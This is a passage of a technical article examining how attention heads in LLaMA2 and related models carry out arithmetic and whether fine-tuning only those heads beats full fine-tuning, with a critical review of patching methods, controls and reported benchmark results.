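# Fine-tuning only the attention heads that drive arithmetic in language models

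## Attention heads, fine-tuning and the tests used

A transformer language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, processes text in a stack of layers, each containing a set of small parallel units called attention heads. A head copies information from earlier points in the text to the current point. When a model does arithmetic, a few of its heads matter far more than the rest. Several research groups have tried to make use of this by finding those heads and training only them. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, trained 32 of the 1,024 heads in LLaMA2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, and reported better results on mathematics with almost no loss on general tests. It is still unclear whether the gain comes from the choice of heads or whether training any equally small part of the model would work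 as well.

### How a transformer completes "3 + 5 ="

Zhang and colleagues report that LLaMA2-7B, given the prompt "3 + 5 =", assigns a probability of 52.93% to "8" and 18.29% to "1", the next most likely output. The model first splits the prompt into tokens, the units of text it reads and produces, with roughly one token per symbol here. LLaMA2 splits longer numbers into single digits, so it answers "42 plus 34" by predicting 7 and then, separately, 6.

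Each token becomes a vector of 4,096 numbers, which starts the residual stream at that token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the original vector and everything the layers have added since. The model makes its prediction from the last position, which holds "=". The vector there initially contains no information about a 3 or a 5. Only attention heads can bring that information over, because every other part of the model works on one position at a time.

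A head does it with four matrices. The query matrix $W_Q$ turns the vector at "=" into a query, and the key matrix $W_K$ turns the vector at each position so far into a key. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the head's width (128 in LLaMA2-7B), gives each position a score. The softmax function converts the scores into weights that add up to one. A head that helps with addition might put most of its weight on "3" and "5". The value matrix $W_V$ then extracts 128 numbers from each position's vector, the head averages them according to the weights, and the output matrix $W_O$ expands the result back to 4,096 numbers, which go into the residual stream at "=". Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the whole operation at position $i$ as

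$$\text{head}(i) = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and $a_{ij}$ the weight on it. The query and key matrices settle where the head looks. The value and output matrices settle what it writes.

After the heads of a layer have written their results to the stream, the layer's MLP multiplies the vector at each position by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by another matrix and adds the product to the stream. LLaMA2 also has a third, gating matrix in each MLP. One MLP layer in LLaMA2-7B holds about 135 million weights, roughly as many as 64 attention heads. After 32 layers, a final matrix converts the vector at "=" into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

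Heads and MLP layers only add to the residual stream, so the logit of "8" is also a sum. Treating the model's normalization steps as fixed rescaling, Ferrando and colleagues split this logit into one term for each head, one for each MLP layer and one for the original token vector. Each term measures only a component's direct contribution, so a head that passes the 3 and the 5 to a later MLP layer may be indispensable even if its own term is tiny.

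The same additivity is what lets someone train a single head. Software usually stores $W_O$ as one large matrix for the whole layer and applies it to the results $r_1, r_2, \dots$ of all the heads, laid end to end. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can cut this matrix into equal blocks, one per head, and get an identical answer:

$$[r_1, r_2, \dots, r_{32}]\,W_O = r_1W_O^{1} + r_2W_O^{2} + \dots + r_{32}W_O^{32}$$

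The query, key and value matrices also divide into one block per head. Each head of LLaMA2-7B therefore has 4 × 4,096 × 128 weights, about 2.1 million, that no other head uses, and a training program can update only those. In many newer models, groups of heads share key and value matrices, so only the query and output blocks belong to a single head.

*Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting* (Oikarinen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the inside of every head unchanged and learns one number per head, which scales that head's contribution up or down. For Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 3.2 billion parameters, this means training only 672 numbers. The method was tested on text classification, so the result has no direct bearing on arithmetic, but it does show that adjusting heads individually can change what a model does. Even when only one head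 is trained, its changed output enters the residual stream and becomes input to all the layers above it.

### Fine-tuning, forgetting and LoRA

Developers build a language model in stages. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) gives the usual order: pretraining on a very large body of text, then supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then often reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning the trainer supplies prompts $x$ with the wanted answers $y$ and adjusts the parameters to maximize

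$$\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

that is, to make each token of the answer more probable given the prompt and the answer so far. For "3 + 5 =" the answer is one token. For a word problem it is usually a worked solution several sentences long, so the training teaches a way of setting out steps along with the sums inside them.

Full fine-tuning can change every parameter, including those that unrelated abilities depend on. When a model loses old abilities while learning a new task, this is called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers measure it by testing the model outside the field it was trained on. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on mathematics or programming and tracked its average score on three tests of common sense and school science. After sixteen passes through 395,000 mathematical questions and answers,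 full fine-tuning had lowered that average to 0.559. Training on programming data lowered it further, to 0.414.

Average scores can miss some of the loss because gains on some questions offset losses on others. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compare results question by question. They count a question as forgotten if the model got it right before training and wrong afterwards, and as a gain if the reverse happened. Lucky guesses distort both counts. If a model scores 46% on a four-option test before and after training, their formula implies that about 10% of the questions would flip from right to wrong through luck alone, assuming that the model guesses evenly among the options and independently each time. Zhang and colleagues report averages, so their flat general scores could hide real losses offset by gains elsewhere.

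How much a fully fine-tuned model forgets also depends on how it is trained. Harmon and colleagues found far less forgetting in widely used training pipelines than earlier research had suggested, and *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* cites evidence that a low learning rate (smaller steps at each update) reduces it. When a selective method is compared with full fine-tuning, it may therefore seem to cause less forgetting partly because the full fine-tuning used settings that made forgetting worse.

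The most common alternative to full fine-tuning is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds a trainable correction:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is a $d \times d$ matrix, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times d$, where the rank $r$ is a small number the user picks. This leaves $2dr$ parameters to train instead of $d^2$. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix at rank 16, that is 131,072 instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8% as many. $B$ starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged when training begins. After training, one can add $BA$ to $W$ and run the model at its original speed.

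By this count, a single head of LLaMA2-7B with all its weights trainable has as many trainable parameters as sixteen such LoRA corrections. LoRA keeps the number of trainable parameters down by restricting the form of the weight changes, usually in matrices that serve all the heads of a layer at once. Training selected heads does so by limiting the changes to a few heads, whose weights can be adjusted freely.

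### What knockout and patching can establish

Researchers test whether a component matters by changing its output and measuring the effect on the model's answer. In a knockout, they replace a head's output with zeros, or with its average over many prompts, and measure how far accuracy falls. In patching, they replace it with the output that the same head produced on an altered prompt. Zhang and colleagues pair "3 + 5 =" with "3 < 5 =", so a drop in the logit of "8" suggests that the patched head responds to the presence of an addition problem. Their variant, path patching, also holds the other heads fixed. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain what such tests can show in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Patching an output from the altered prompt into the normal run tests whether the component is necessary. Patching in the opposite direction tests whether it is sufficient to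 restore the answer, and the two tests can give different results. Some models have backup heads that take over when the usual one fails, which makes the usual one look less important than it is. Patching also misses any component that behaves identically on both prompts, however much the sum depends on it.

None of this establishes that training the component would help. A knockout measures what the current model loses without a component, whereas the benefit of fine-tuning depends on what further updates to that component can add. A head can even affect arithmetic by making it worse. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) set up to three heads to zero, with no training, and the arithmetic accuracy of the small model SmolLM3 rose from 70.4% to 83.5% on problems they had not used to choose the heads. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct went from 68.0% to 74.3%, though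 Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gained only 1.4 points. For stored facts, the link between where a model holds something and where best to change it is weaker still. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) edited facts in the model GPT-J and found that the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success; adding the measurements of where each fact was stored raised this to 94.8%. They studied facts and MLP layers, so their warning extends to arithmetic and attention heads only by analogy. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) adds that components which look marginal now can prove important for later updates. A random-component control checks directly whether the choice of components matters, by repeating the same training on equally many components picked at random and comparing the results.

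### The tests, and two kinds of arithmetic

Most of the mathematics scores come from five collections of word problems. GSM8K has about 8,500 grade-school problems, most of which take several steps; 1,319 are reserved for testing. AddSub contains short problems that need only addition and subtraction, and SingleEq contains problems that a single equation can express. SVAMP contains simple problems of that kind, rewritten so that a model can't solve them from surface cues alone. In a typical one, Danny has 12 bottle caps and finds 53 more at the park, and the model must give the total. GSM-Symbolic uses GSM8K problems as templates and fills in new names and numbers. A model that does well on GSM8K and much worse on GSM-Symbolic has probably memorized some of the original problems.

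The experiments use four other tests to measure general ability. MMLU has four-option questions across 57 school, university and professional subjects. TriviaQA has trivia questions with short free-form answers. TruthfulQA has questions that are likely to draw a popular falsehood as an answer, such as a superstition or an urban legend. CSQA normally stands for CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, but Zhang and colleagues cite a different dataset, Complex Sequential Question Answering, which has linked questions that draw on a database of facts. It is unclear which of the two they ran.

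All five mathematics tests consist of word problems. A bare calculation such as "47 + 85 =" gives the numbers and the operation, whereas a word problem requires the model to find the numbers in the text and work out what to do with them, and in which order, before calculating. Zhang and colleagues saw this difference inside LLaMA2-7B. Of the ten heads that mattered most on GSM8K questions, six were also among the top ten for simple calculation sentences. The other four attended mainly to ordinary text, such as the "GB" in a question about a USB drive. Knocking out those four lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 26% and on the simple sentences by only 2%.

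A higher GSM8K score can therefore come from better calculation, better reading, or a habit of laying out solutions in the format needed for scoring. A model may also learn two-digit sums perfectly and gain nothing on GSM8K if its errors came from planning. Zhang and colleagues chose their heads using simple calculation sentences, then trained and scored the model on word problems, so their main result already depends on applying heads found with one kind of task to another.

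## How the arithmetic heads in LLaMA2 were found

For each of the 1,024 heads in LLaMA2-7B, Zhang and colleagues measured how far the logit of the correct answer fell when they replaced that head's output with the one it would give if the prompt contained no calculation. They then trained the 32 heads whose replacement lowered the logit most, which raised accuracy on GSM8K from 14.6% to 27.4%.

### Sentences with and without a sum

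For addition, Zhang and colleagues generated 10,000 sentences from 36 templates, filling in random names, objects and numbers. Some are bare equations, statements or questions. Others put the sum into a short story about apples or a span of time, such as a war that lasts 5 years from 1723 to 172_, where the model has to supply the 8. Subtraction, multiplication and division have their own templates. The models gave the correct token an average probability of 82%, and the researchers kept only the sentences that the models completed correctly.

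Every sentence is missing only its last token. LLaMA2 writes a two-digit answer one digit at a time, so the prompt has to include the first digit. For example, given "42 plus 34 is equal to 7", the model only needs to produce the 6. The first digit already includes any carry from the ones column, so these prompts can't reveal a head that computes carries.

Each sentence has an altered version with the same grammar but without the words that call for a calculation. "42 plus 34" becomes "42 nothing 34", and the model's top guess changes from 6 to 8. In one of the apple stories, Mary gains 4 cups instead of 4 apples, and the question is how many tables John has. The numbers in these examples stay the same, so a head is not credited for copying the 42 if it does so in the same way with or without a sum.

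*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) used a different pairing to search for the arithmetic circuit in Llama3-8B and three other models. It paired each calculation with another chosen at random, such as "226 – 68 =" with "21 + 17 =". Both the numbers and the operation can differ, so the search also picks up heads that copy numbers regardless of the operation.

### Path patching, step by step

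The method comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, identifies which of two people in a sentence receives a gift. Zhang and colleagues apply it to one head and one pair of prompts at a time. They number layers and heads from zero, so head 12.22 is head 22 of layer 12.

1. Run the model on "3 + 5 =" and on "3 < 5 =", saving what every head outputs in each run.
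2. Run "3 + 5 =" again, but at the last position replace the output of head 12.22 with its saved output from "3 < 5 =".
3. Hold all the other heads to their saved outputs from "3 + 5 =", and let the MLP layers recompute.
4. Read off the new logit of "8" and compute the score

$$s = \frac{\text{logit}_{\text{patched}} - \text{logit}_{\text{original}}}{\text{logit}_{\text{original}}}$$

Zhang and colleagues average $s$ over all the pairs and repeat the procedure for the next head. In an invented example, if the logit of "8" falls from 20.0 to 16.8, the score is −3.2/20.0, or −16%. If the logit for a second pair falls from 25.0 to 22.0, its score is −12%, and the average is −14%. They call a head a key head if its average is below −5%.

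Their paper describes the third step in two ways. The pseudocode holds every other component fixed, including the MLP layers, while the appendix lets the MLP layers recompute, as in the original method. The results fit the appendix better. If the MLP layers were fixed, a head that merely copies the 3 and the 5 to the last position would mostly affect the logits of "3" and "5", barely affecting that of "8". But heads that attend to the operands are among the highest-ranked.

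*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) splits a component's total effect into a direct part and an indirect part that runs through other components. Zhang and colleagues hold the other heads fixed, so their score leaves out any effect that one head has through another. Suppose a head in layer 5 marks the number 5 as the second operand, and head 12.22 uses the mark to find it. Patching the layer-5 head would then change nothing, because 12.22 keeps its saved output whatever happens in earlier layers.

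*Interpretability in the Wild* avoided this problem by repeating the search. The first round found three heads in layers 9 and 10 that write the correct name. A second round looked for heads that affect where those three attend, and found four more in layers 7 and 8. Further rounds led back to the first layers. Zhang and colleagues stopped after the first round, which partly explains why they found no key heads in the early layers of LLaMA2.

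Some evidence suggests that LLaMA2-7B has heads that one round of path patching would miss. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) applied path patching to the same model on a modified addition task, in which every answer is one too high and the model has to infer this from four examples. Seven of the heads it found attend to the previous token at earlier points in the prompt, so their output can reach the final answer only through other heads. None of the heads it lists is in Zhang and colleagues' top ten, though some difference would be expected because the tasks differ.

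The omission may not matter much for ordinary sums. Nikankin and colleagues recomputed everything after the patched component, which captures indirect effects too, and still found that very few heads in Llama3-8B matter. Each of those heads copies information from one position, either an operand's or the operator's, to the last position.

### A percentage of a logit

Another weakness of the score is that logits have no natural zero. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all of them leaves every probability unchanged but changes the score. In the invented example, the logits would now fall from 30.0 to 26.8 and from 35.0 to 32.0, and the average change would shrink from −14% to about −10%. A weaker head that lowers a logit from 20.0 to 18.8 scores −6% and counts as a key head, but after the shift it would score −4% and no longer count. The order of the heads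 on any single prompt stays the same, so the top of the ranking is fairly safe. But the −5% cutoff is arbitrary, and so is the resulting number of key heads.

Heimersheim and Nanda note that a raw logit tends to work in practice, but they prefer the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. A raw logit can give credit to a head that raises many logits at once. On "3 + 5 =", the logit of "8" is only about 1.06 above that of the runner-up, "1". If a patch lowers the logit of "8" by 1.2 and leaves that of "1" unchanged, the model gets the sum wrong. If it lowers both by 1.2, "8" still has the higher logit, even though its raw logit has fallen by the same amount as in the first case.

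The altered sentences reduce this problem somewhat. After "3 < 5 =" the model's five most likely tokens are all digits, so a head that only signals that a digit comes next probably behaves similarly on both prompts. But the choice of measure can change the results considerably. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that, when GPT-2 XL recalls facts, the last word of the subject seemed much more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

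### Which heads rank highest, and what they attend to

Fewer than 5% of the heads in LLaMA2-7B have a noteworthy effect on the answer. Patching head 12.22 lowers the correct answer's logit by 14.0%. Patching a few other heads raises it. Addition and subtraction share almost all their key heads, though the sizes of the effects differ. Multiplication and division have more key heads.

Zhang and colleagues place the key heads mainly in layers 12 to 17, but only five of their top ten are in that range (12.22, 13.11, 14.27, 15.26 and 16.0). The other five are 11.8, 18.24, 18.26, 22.25 and 30.31. A late head such as 30.31 needs a separate check, because a head near the output can push towards the answer without being needed for it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) gives an example from a task with three numbers. The two late heads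 whose outputs pointed most clearly to the answer attended mostly to the start-of-text marker, and removing either one left accuracy at 100%. Setting one MLP layer to zero reduced accuracy to 73.7%.

Zhang and colleagues averaged the key heads' attention over 1,000 sentences to see what the heads respond to. Heads 12.22 and 13.11 attend mostly to the operands, and heads 11.8 and 14.2 to the operator, whether it appears as "+" or as "plus". When the researchers repeated the search on powers ("3 to the power of 2"), they found the same four heads, along with 15.15.

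It is a little surprising that the operand heads score at all, because both prompts contain the same operands. Head 12.22 must write something different when there is no sum to do, so it doesn't simply copy numbers. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) found similar evidence in five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families by comparing the circuits they use for different tasks. The models used similar circuits to calculate "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three", but different ones to spell out "2 * 1 + 3" in words.

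### Where the answer comes from

The heads deliver the operands, but the MLP layers seem to produce the answer. Patching MLP layers up to layer 16 barely changes the correct answer's logit, but after layer 17, each one changes it by around 10%. Zhang and colleagues patch only the last position, so they don't test how MLP layers process the numbers at their own positions in the prompt. Nikankin and colleagues patched every position and found that in Llama3-8B the first MLP layer has a noticeable effect at the operands and the operator.

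Zhang and colleagues also compared the input and output of each MLP layer with the vectors that the model uses to score number tokens. Similarity to the two operands is near zero up to layer 12, rises sharply between layers 12 and 17, and then declines. From layer 17 onwards, the MLP layers add more and more of the correct answer and less of the wrong ones. For "4 + 3 =", the numbers 3 and 4 rank highest at layers 17 and 19, then 6 and 1 at layers 20 and 21, and 7 at layers 22, 23, 25 and 27. The researchers liken this to how a computer adds in binary, but one sum is weak evidence for that comparison.

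Nikankin and colleagues have a better-tested account for Llama3-8B. About 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each middle or late MLP layer are enough to produce most correct answers, and most of these neurons follow a simple rule. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Each neuron contributes a little, and the correct answer ends up with the highest logit because several neurons raise it at once. Disabling the neurons whose rules apply to a given prompt reduced accuracy far more than disabling the same number of neurons whose rules don't.

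### Knocking out the key heads

A high score shows that a head affects a logit, but not that the model needs the head. Zhang and colleagues therefore knocked out heads one after another, replacing each head's output with its average over the altered sentences, and counted correct answers. When they knocked out heads in order of rank, accuracy dropped sharply, falling by 69% once the top ten were gone. When they did so in random order, accuracy changed by no more than about 2%. Because this test counts correct answers, the arbitrary zero of the logits doesn't affect it.

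The random comparison is easy to beat, because if fewer than 5% of heads matter, ten heads picked at random will include less than one of them on average. The result confirms that few heads matter and that the ranking finds important ones, but picking the random heads from the same middle layers would have been a harder test.

Knocking out the key heads also hurts performance on prompts unlike those used to find them. Accuracy on SVAMP fell from 34.7% to 11.8%, a relative drop of 66%. Asked when the five-year war that began in 1723 ended, the model now completes the year as 1723. It also fails on "281 + 135 =", where the first digit of the answer does depend on a carry, but this single example is weak evidence about carrying in general.

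A model that had lost its general command of language would also fail these tests. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues ran the humanities questions from MMLU. Accuracy was 42.9% with the heads intact and 42.6% without them, so general damage is unlikely. The result doesn't show that the heads do only arithmetic, because humanities questions seldom require a model to keep track of numbers. Copying figures from a table, with no sums involved, would have been a better test of that.

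Kisako and colleagues tested the separation from language more directly. They kept the connections that matter most for one task (its circuit), replaced the signals on all others with signals from an altered prompt, and measured how well the model did a second task. Arithmetic circuits helped little with grammatical agreement or with naming the category a word belongs to, and language circuits helped little with arithmetic. They caution that a small number of shared connections may still matter a lot.

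### The heads that word problems add

Zhang and colleagues repeated the search on GSM8K, changing the request to calculate how many gigabytes are free on a USB drive into a request to describe their location. The six heads that appear in both top tens are 11.8, 12.22, 13.11, 15.26, 16.0 and 22.25. The four text-reading heads found only on GSM8K are 14.31, 19.6, 21.17 and 29.5. Knocking out different groups gave these relative changes in accuracy:

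| Heads knocked out | Simple sentences | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten for simple sentences | −69% | not reported |
| Top ten for GSM8K | not reported | −65% |
| The six shared heads | −56% | −52% |
| The four found only on GSM8K | −2% | −26% |

The two groups appear to contribute separately to accuracy. Knocking out the shared heads leaves 48% of the GSM8K accuracy, and knocking out the other four leaves 74%. If these losses were independent, knocking out all ten heads would leave about 36%, close to the measured 35%. However, LLaMA2-7B solves only 14.6% of GSM8K with all its heads intact, so a 26% fall is about 4 percentage points.

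Zhang and colleagues don't report GSM8K results without the four heads that made the top ten only for simple sentences (14.27, 18.24, 18.26 and 30.31). Those heads rank high enough to be among the 32 chosen for training, but it is unclear whether they help with word problems at all. The four text heads have the opposite problem, since there is no particular reason to expect a ranking based on simple sentences to include them.

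Kisako and colleagues also found that the circuit for word problems from GSM-Plus, a set of reworked GSM8K problems, fell somewhere between the circuits for calculating and those for converting expressions into words and back. This finding is shaky because their models got only 11.4% to 36.8% of these problems right when they had to answer immediately.

### LLaMA2-13B and Mistral-7B

Zhang and colleagues ran the same search on LLaMA2-13B, which has 40 layers of 40 heads, and on Mistral-7B. Both have a few key heads scattered through the middle layers. In the MLP layers of all three models, similarity to the operands starts to rise at layer 13. It peaks at layer 18 in the two LLaMA2 models and at layer 20 in Mistral-7B.

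So at least these three models share a general layout, but the search for individual heads has to be repeated for each new model. Head 12.22 in one model has no particular relation to head 12.22 in another, and *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) found different heads in the first Llama-7B. Zhang and colleagues report knockouts only for LLaMA2-7B, so the evidence for the other two models is the patching scores and the behavior of the MLP layers.

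### Correct answers only

Zhang and colleagues discarded every sentence that the model got wrong, so their ranking shows which heads support sums the model already gets right. Discarding errors is normal when the aim is to explain an ability, and Nikankin and colleagues did it too. The choice is less obvious when the aim is to pick parts to train, because a head can be essential for "3 + 5 =" and already work perfectly.

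Nikankin and colleagues examined failures separately, comparing 50 calculations that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, the wrong ones had more MLP neurons whose rules applied, but together those neurons raised the correct logit slightly less. If LLaMA2's errors arise in the same way, the fault may be in the MLP layers, which the main version of the training leaves unchanged. It could also be in an earlier attention head, since a neuron may respond weakly because a head gave it an imprecise copy of the operand. Llama3-8B also treats any number up to 1,000 as one token, whereas LLaMA2 works digit by digit, and Nikankin and colleagues say this difference might change their conclusions. Finding where LLaMA2's errors arise would take patching experiments on sentences where it gets the sum wrong, but Zhang and colleagues removed those sentences at the start.

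## Training only 32 heads of LLaMA2

In their method, Precise SFT, Zhang and colleagues use supervised fine-tuning to train LLaMA2-7B on word problems, but update only the 32 heads ranked highest by patching. The model gained an average of 14.6 points across four mathematics tests, compared with 12.9 for full fine-tuning, and its scores on two general tests barely changed. However, they report no run with 32 other heads, so the ranking itself may have contributed nothing to these results.

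### The procedure

1. Pool the training problems from GSM8K, AddSub, SingleEq and SVAMP.
2. Freeze the model, then unfreeze the query, key, value and output matrices of the 32 heads.
3. Run 128 problems through the model and compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which each unfrozen weight should move to make the right answers more probable.
4. Multiply each head's gradient by $H/h$, where $H$ is the number of heads in its layer and $h$ is the number of unfrozen ones.
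5. Update the unfrozen weights at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, and repeat until the model has gone through all the problems twice.

The learning rate rises to its full value over the first 2% of the run, and a weight decay of 0.1 shrinks the weights slightly at every update. Zhang and colleagues don't give the size of the pooled training set. GSM8K has roughly 7,500 training problems and the other three collections are much smaller, so the run probably takes only 120 to 150 updates.

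Each attention head in LLaMA2-7B has about 2.1 million weights (4 × 4,096 × 128), so 32 heads have about 67 million, or 1% of the model. LLaMA2-13B uses vectors of 5,120 numbers instead of 4,096, so 32 of its heads have 84 million weights, about 0.6% of the total.

Standard training libraries can only freeze or unfreeze a whole matrix, but a head's weights fill only part of each matrix. The query weights of head 12.22, for example, are columns 2,816 to 2,943 of its layer's 4,096-by-4,096 query matrix. To train one head, a programmer can unfreeze the whole matrix and set the gradient to zero outside that head's columns (or its rows, in the output matrix). *S2FT* (Yang, Leng and colleagues, 2024) instead reorders the heads so that the chosen ones sit side by side, and computes gradients for that block alone.

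Weight decay needs a mask too, because it changes weights even when their gradient is zero. The effect of omitting the mask depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. With AdamW, a common choice for language models, each update at these settings would shrink the supposedly frozen weights by two parts in a million, or about 0.03% over the run, which is harmless. The original Adam adds the decay to the gradient and then normalizes the sum, so the supposedly frozen weights would move about as far as the trained ones. Zhang and colleagues don't describe how they handled weight decay.

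They don't name their optimizer either, and the effect of the $H/h$ factor depends on it. In a layer with one trained head the factor is 32, and in a layer with four it is 8. The pseudocode uses plain gradient descent, where multiplying the gradient by 32 is the same as raising the learning rate to $6.4 \times 10^{-4}$. Adam instead divides a running average of the gradient, $m$, by the square root of a running average of its square, $v$. If every gradient is $c$ times larger, the update becomes

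$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{c\,m}{\sqrt{c^2 v}+\epsilon} \approx -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The factor $c$ cancels. Warm-up and weight decay are typical of training with Adam, and plain gradient descent at $2 \times 10^{-5}$ would barely move a language model in 150 updates. So Zhang and colleagues most likely used a form of Adam, in which case the rescaling did almost nothing. If they did use plain gradient descent, the 32 heads took steps up to 32 times larger than the same heads took in full fine-tuning, and the two methods did not really have the same settings.

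### Results for both models

| | 7B untrained | 7B full | 7B 32 heads | 13B untrained | 13B full | 13B 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.6 | 24.6 | 27.4 | 28.7 | 44.6 | 46.3 |
| AddSub | 30.5 | 53.7 | 50.6 | 33.7 | 62.2 | 61.1 |
| SingleEq | 65.4 | 68.2 | 69.7 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 82.2 |
| SVAMP | 34.7 | 50.3 | 55.8 | 45.7 | 62.8 | 66.6 |
| MMLU | 46.0 | 40.5 | 46.4 | 54.8 | 50.2 | 55.0 |
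| CSQA | 59.8 | 54.0 | 59.6 | 67.3 | 62.0 | 67.2 |
| Training speed (problems per second) | – | 15 | 50 | – | 8 | 34 |

In both models, training 32 heads scored higher than full fine-tuning on GSM8K, SingleEq and SVAMP, and lower on AddSub. Most of these gaps are small. On GSM8K the 7B models differ by 2.8 points, or 37 of the 1,319 test questions. The standard error of that difference is about 1.7 points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent, so two equally good models could easily differ by a point or two. Zhang and colleagues report only one score for each version, so the variation between training runs with different random seeds is also unknown. The gain over the untrained model is 12.8 points, or about 169 questions, and is much less likely to be due to chance.

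The methods differ more clearly on the general tests. Full fine-tuning lowered both models' MMLU and CSQA scores by about five points, while training the 32 heads changed no general score by more than 0.4.

Training the heads was also 3.3 times as fast in the 7B model and 4.3 times as fast in the 13B. Less computation explains only part of the speedup. The model still has to process every problem in full, and the gradient has to be computed from the output back to the lowest trained head. If that head is in layer 11, as the ranking suggests, training takes a little over half the computation of full fine-tuning, so it should be slightly less than twice as fast. The rest of the speedup presumably comes from not having to store and synchronize optimizer data for billions of weights across eight GPUs, as full fine-tuning does. Yang and colleagues measured speedups of 1.5 to 2.7 times on a single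 GPU with their own method of training selected parts of a model.

### From 8 heads to every MLP layer

Zhang and colleagues also varied how much of LLaMA2-7B they trained. They added heads in order of rank, then kept the top 32 and added MLP layers.

| Parts trained | Weights (billions) | Problems per second | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 heads | 0.017 | 58 | 25.4 | 45.1 |
| 16 heads | 0.033 | 52 | 26.5 | 45.8 |
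| 32 heads | 0.067 | 50 | 27.4 | 46.4 |
| 48 heads | 0.101 | 46 | 27.4 | 46.4 |
| 64 heads | 0.134 | 40 | 27.3 | 45.5 |
| 32 heads, 1 MLP layer | 0.202 | 44 | 27.5 | 46.0 |
| 32 heads, 2 MLP layers | 0.338 | 38 | 27.7 | 45.7 |
| 32 heads, 3 MLP layers | 0.473 | 31 | 28.0 | 45.2 |
| 32 heads, 6 MLP layers | 0.879 | 26 | 28.2 | 44.9 |
| 32 heads, all MLP layers | 4.396 | 19 | 29.2 | 43.9 |
| Whole model | 6.7 | 15 | 24.6 | 40.5 |

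Training just eight heads, a quarter of one percent of the model, provides 10.8 of the 12.8 points gained on GSM8K. This could mean that the top-ranked heads are the ones worth training, but it could equally mean that the training teaches something easy, such as how to set out a solution, which any eight heads could learn. The curve would look the same either way because heads are always added in order of rank. Training only the heads ranked 33 to 64 would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

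The number of heads, 32, also seems to have been chosen using the same GSM8K and MMLU scores that are reported as results. This makes little difference to GSM8K, where the scores for 32, 48 and 64 heads are within 0.1 of each other. But full fine-tuning had no comparable setting chosen this way to improve its scores.

Adding MLP layers slowly improves GSM8K and lowers MMLU. With all 32 of them, the model gains another 1.8 points on GSM8K and loses 2.5 on MMLU. If LLaMA2's mistakes arise mainly in its MLP layers, as Nikankin and colleagues' work on Llama3-8B might suggest, training them should help more than this. But GSM8K is a poor test of that idea, because many errors on word problems aren't errors of calculation.

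The last two rows are the most surprising. Training the 32 heads and all the MLP layers gives 29.2 on GSM8K. Full fine-tuning adds only the other 992 heads and the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back, but the score falls to 24.6, and MMLU drops by another 3.4 points. If we take these results at face value, training the remaining heads does harm, which would be a good argument for leaving most heads frozen.

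It isn't necessarily an argument for training these 32 heads. In *ALPS*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three newer Llama models on mathematical instructions, and in one comparison they froze the query, key and value matrices of every head. All three models scored higher on GSM8K than with full fine-tuning, the smallest by 5.5 points and the others by 1.4 and 1.1. So freezing these matrices can help even when nobody has selected any heads to train. On MATH, which has harder competition problems, the same freezing lowered the scores of the two larger models by 2.9 and 5.0 points.

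### No run with random heads

The obvious control is to train 32 heads chosen at random, but Zhang and colleagues compare key heads with random ones only in the knockout test, which measures what the model relies on before fine-tuning. Training ten random sets would have taken about an hour, plus testing time, since one run over the pooled data would take five or six minutes at 50 problems per second. Ideally, each set would have the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen 32, because heads in the middle of the model may be more useful to train regardless of their role in arithmetic.

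Some later experiments include random selection, though none of them repeats this one. Chen and colleagues chose 10% of the heads by comparing each head's weights in the original model with its weights in a version already fine-tuned on the task, and picking those that had changed most. They also tried a random 10%. Their GSM8K scores were:

| Model | Full fine-tuning | Attention frozen | Random heads | Chosen heads |
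|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 17.8 | 23.4 | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.8 | 33.2 | 35.0 | 34.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.0 | 64.1 | 62.4 | 64.1 |

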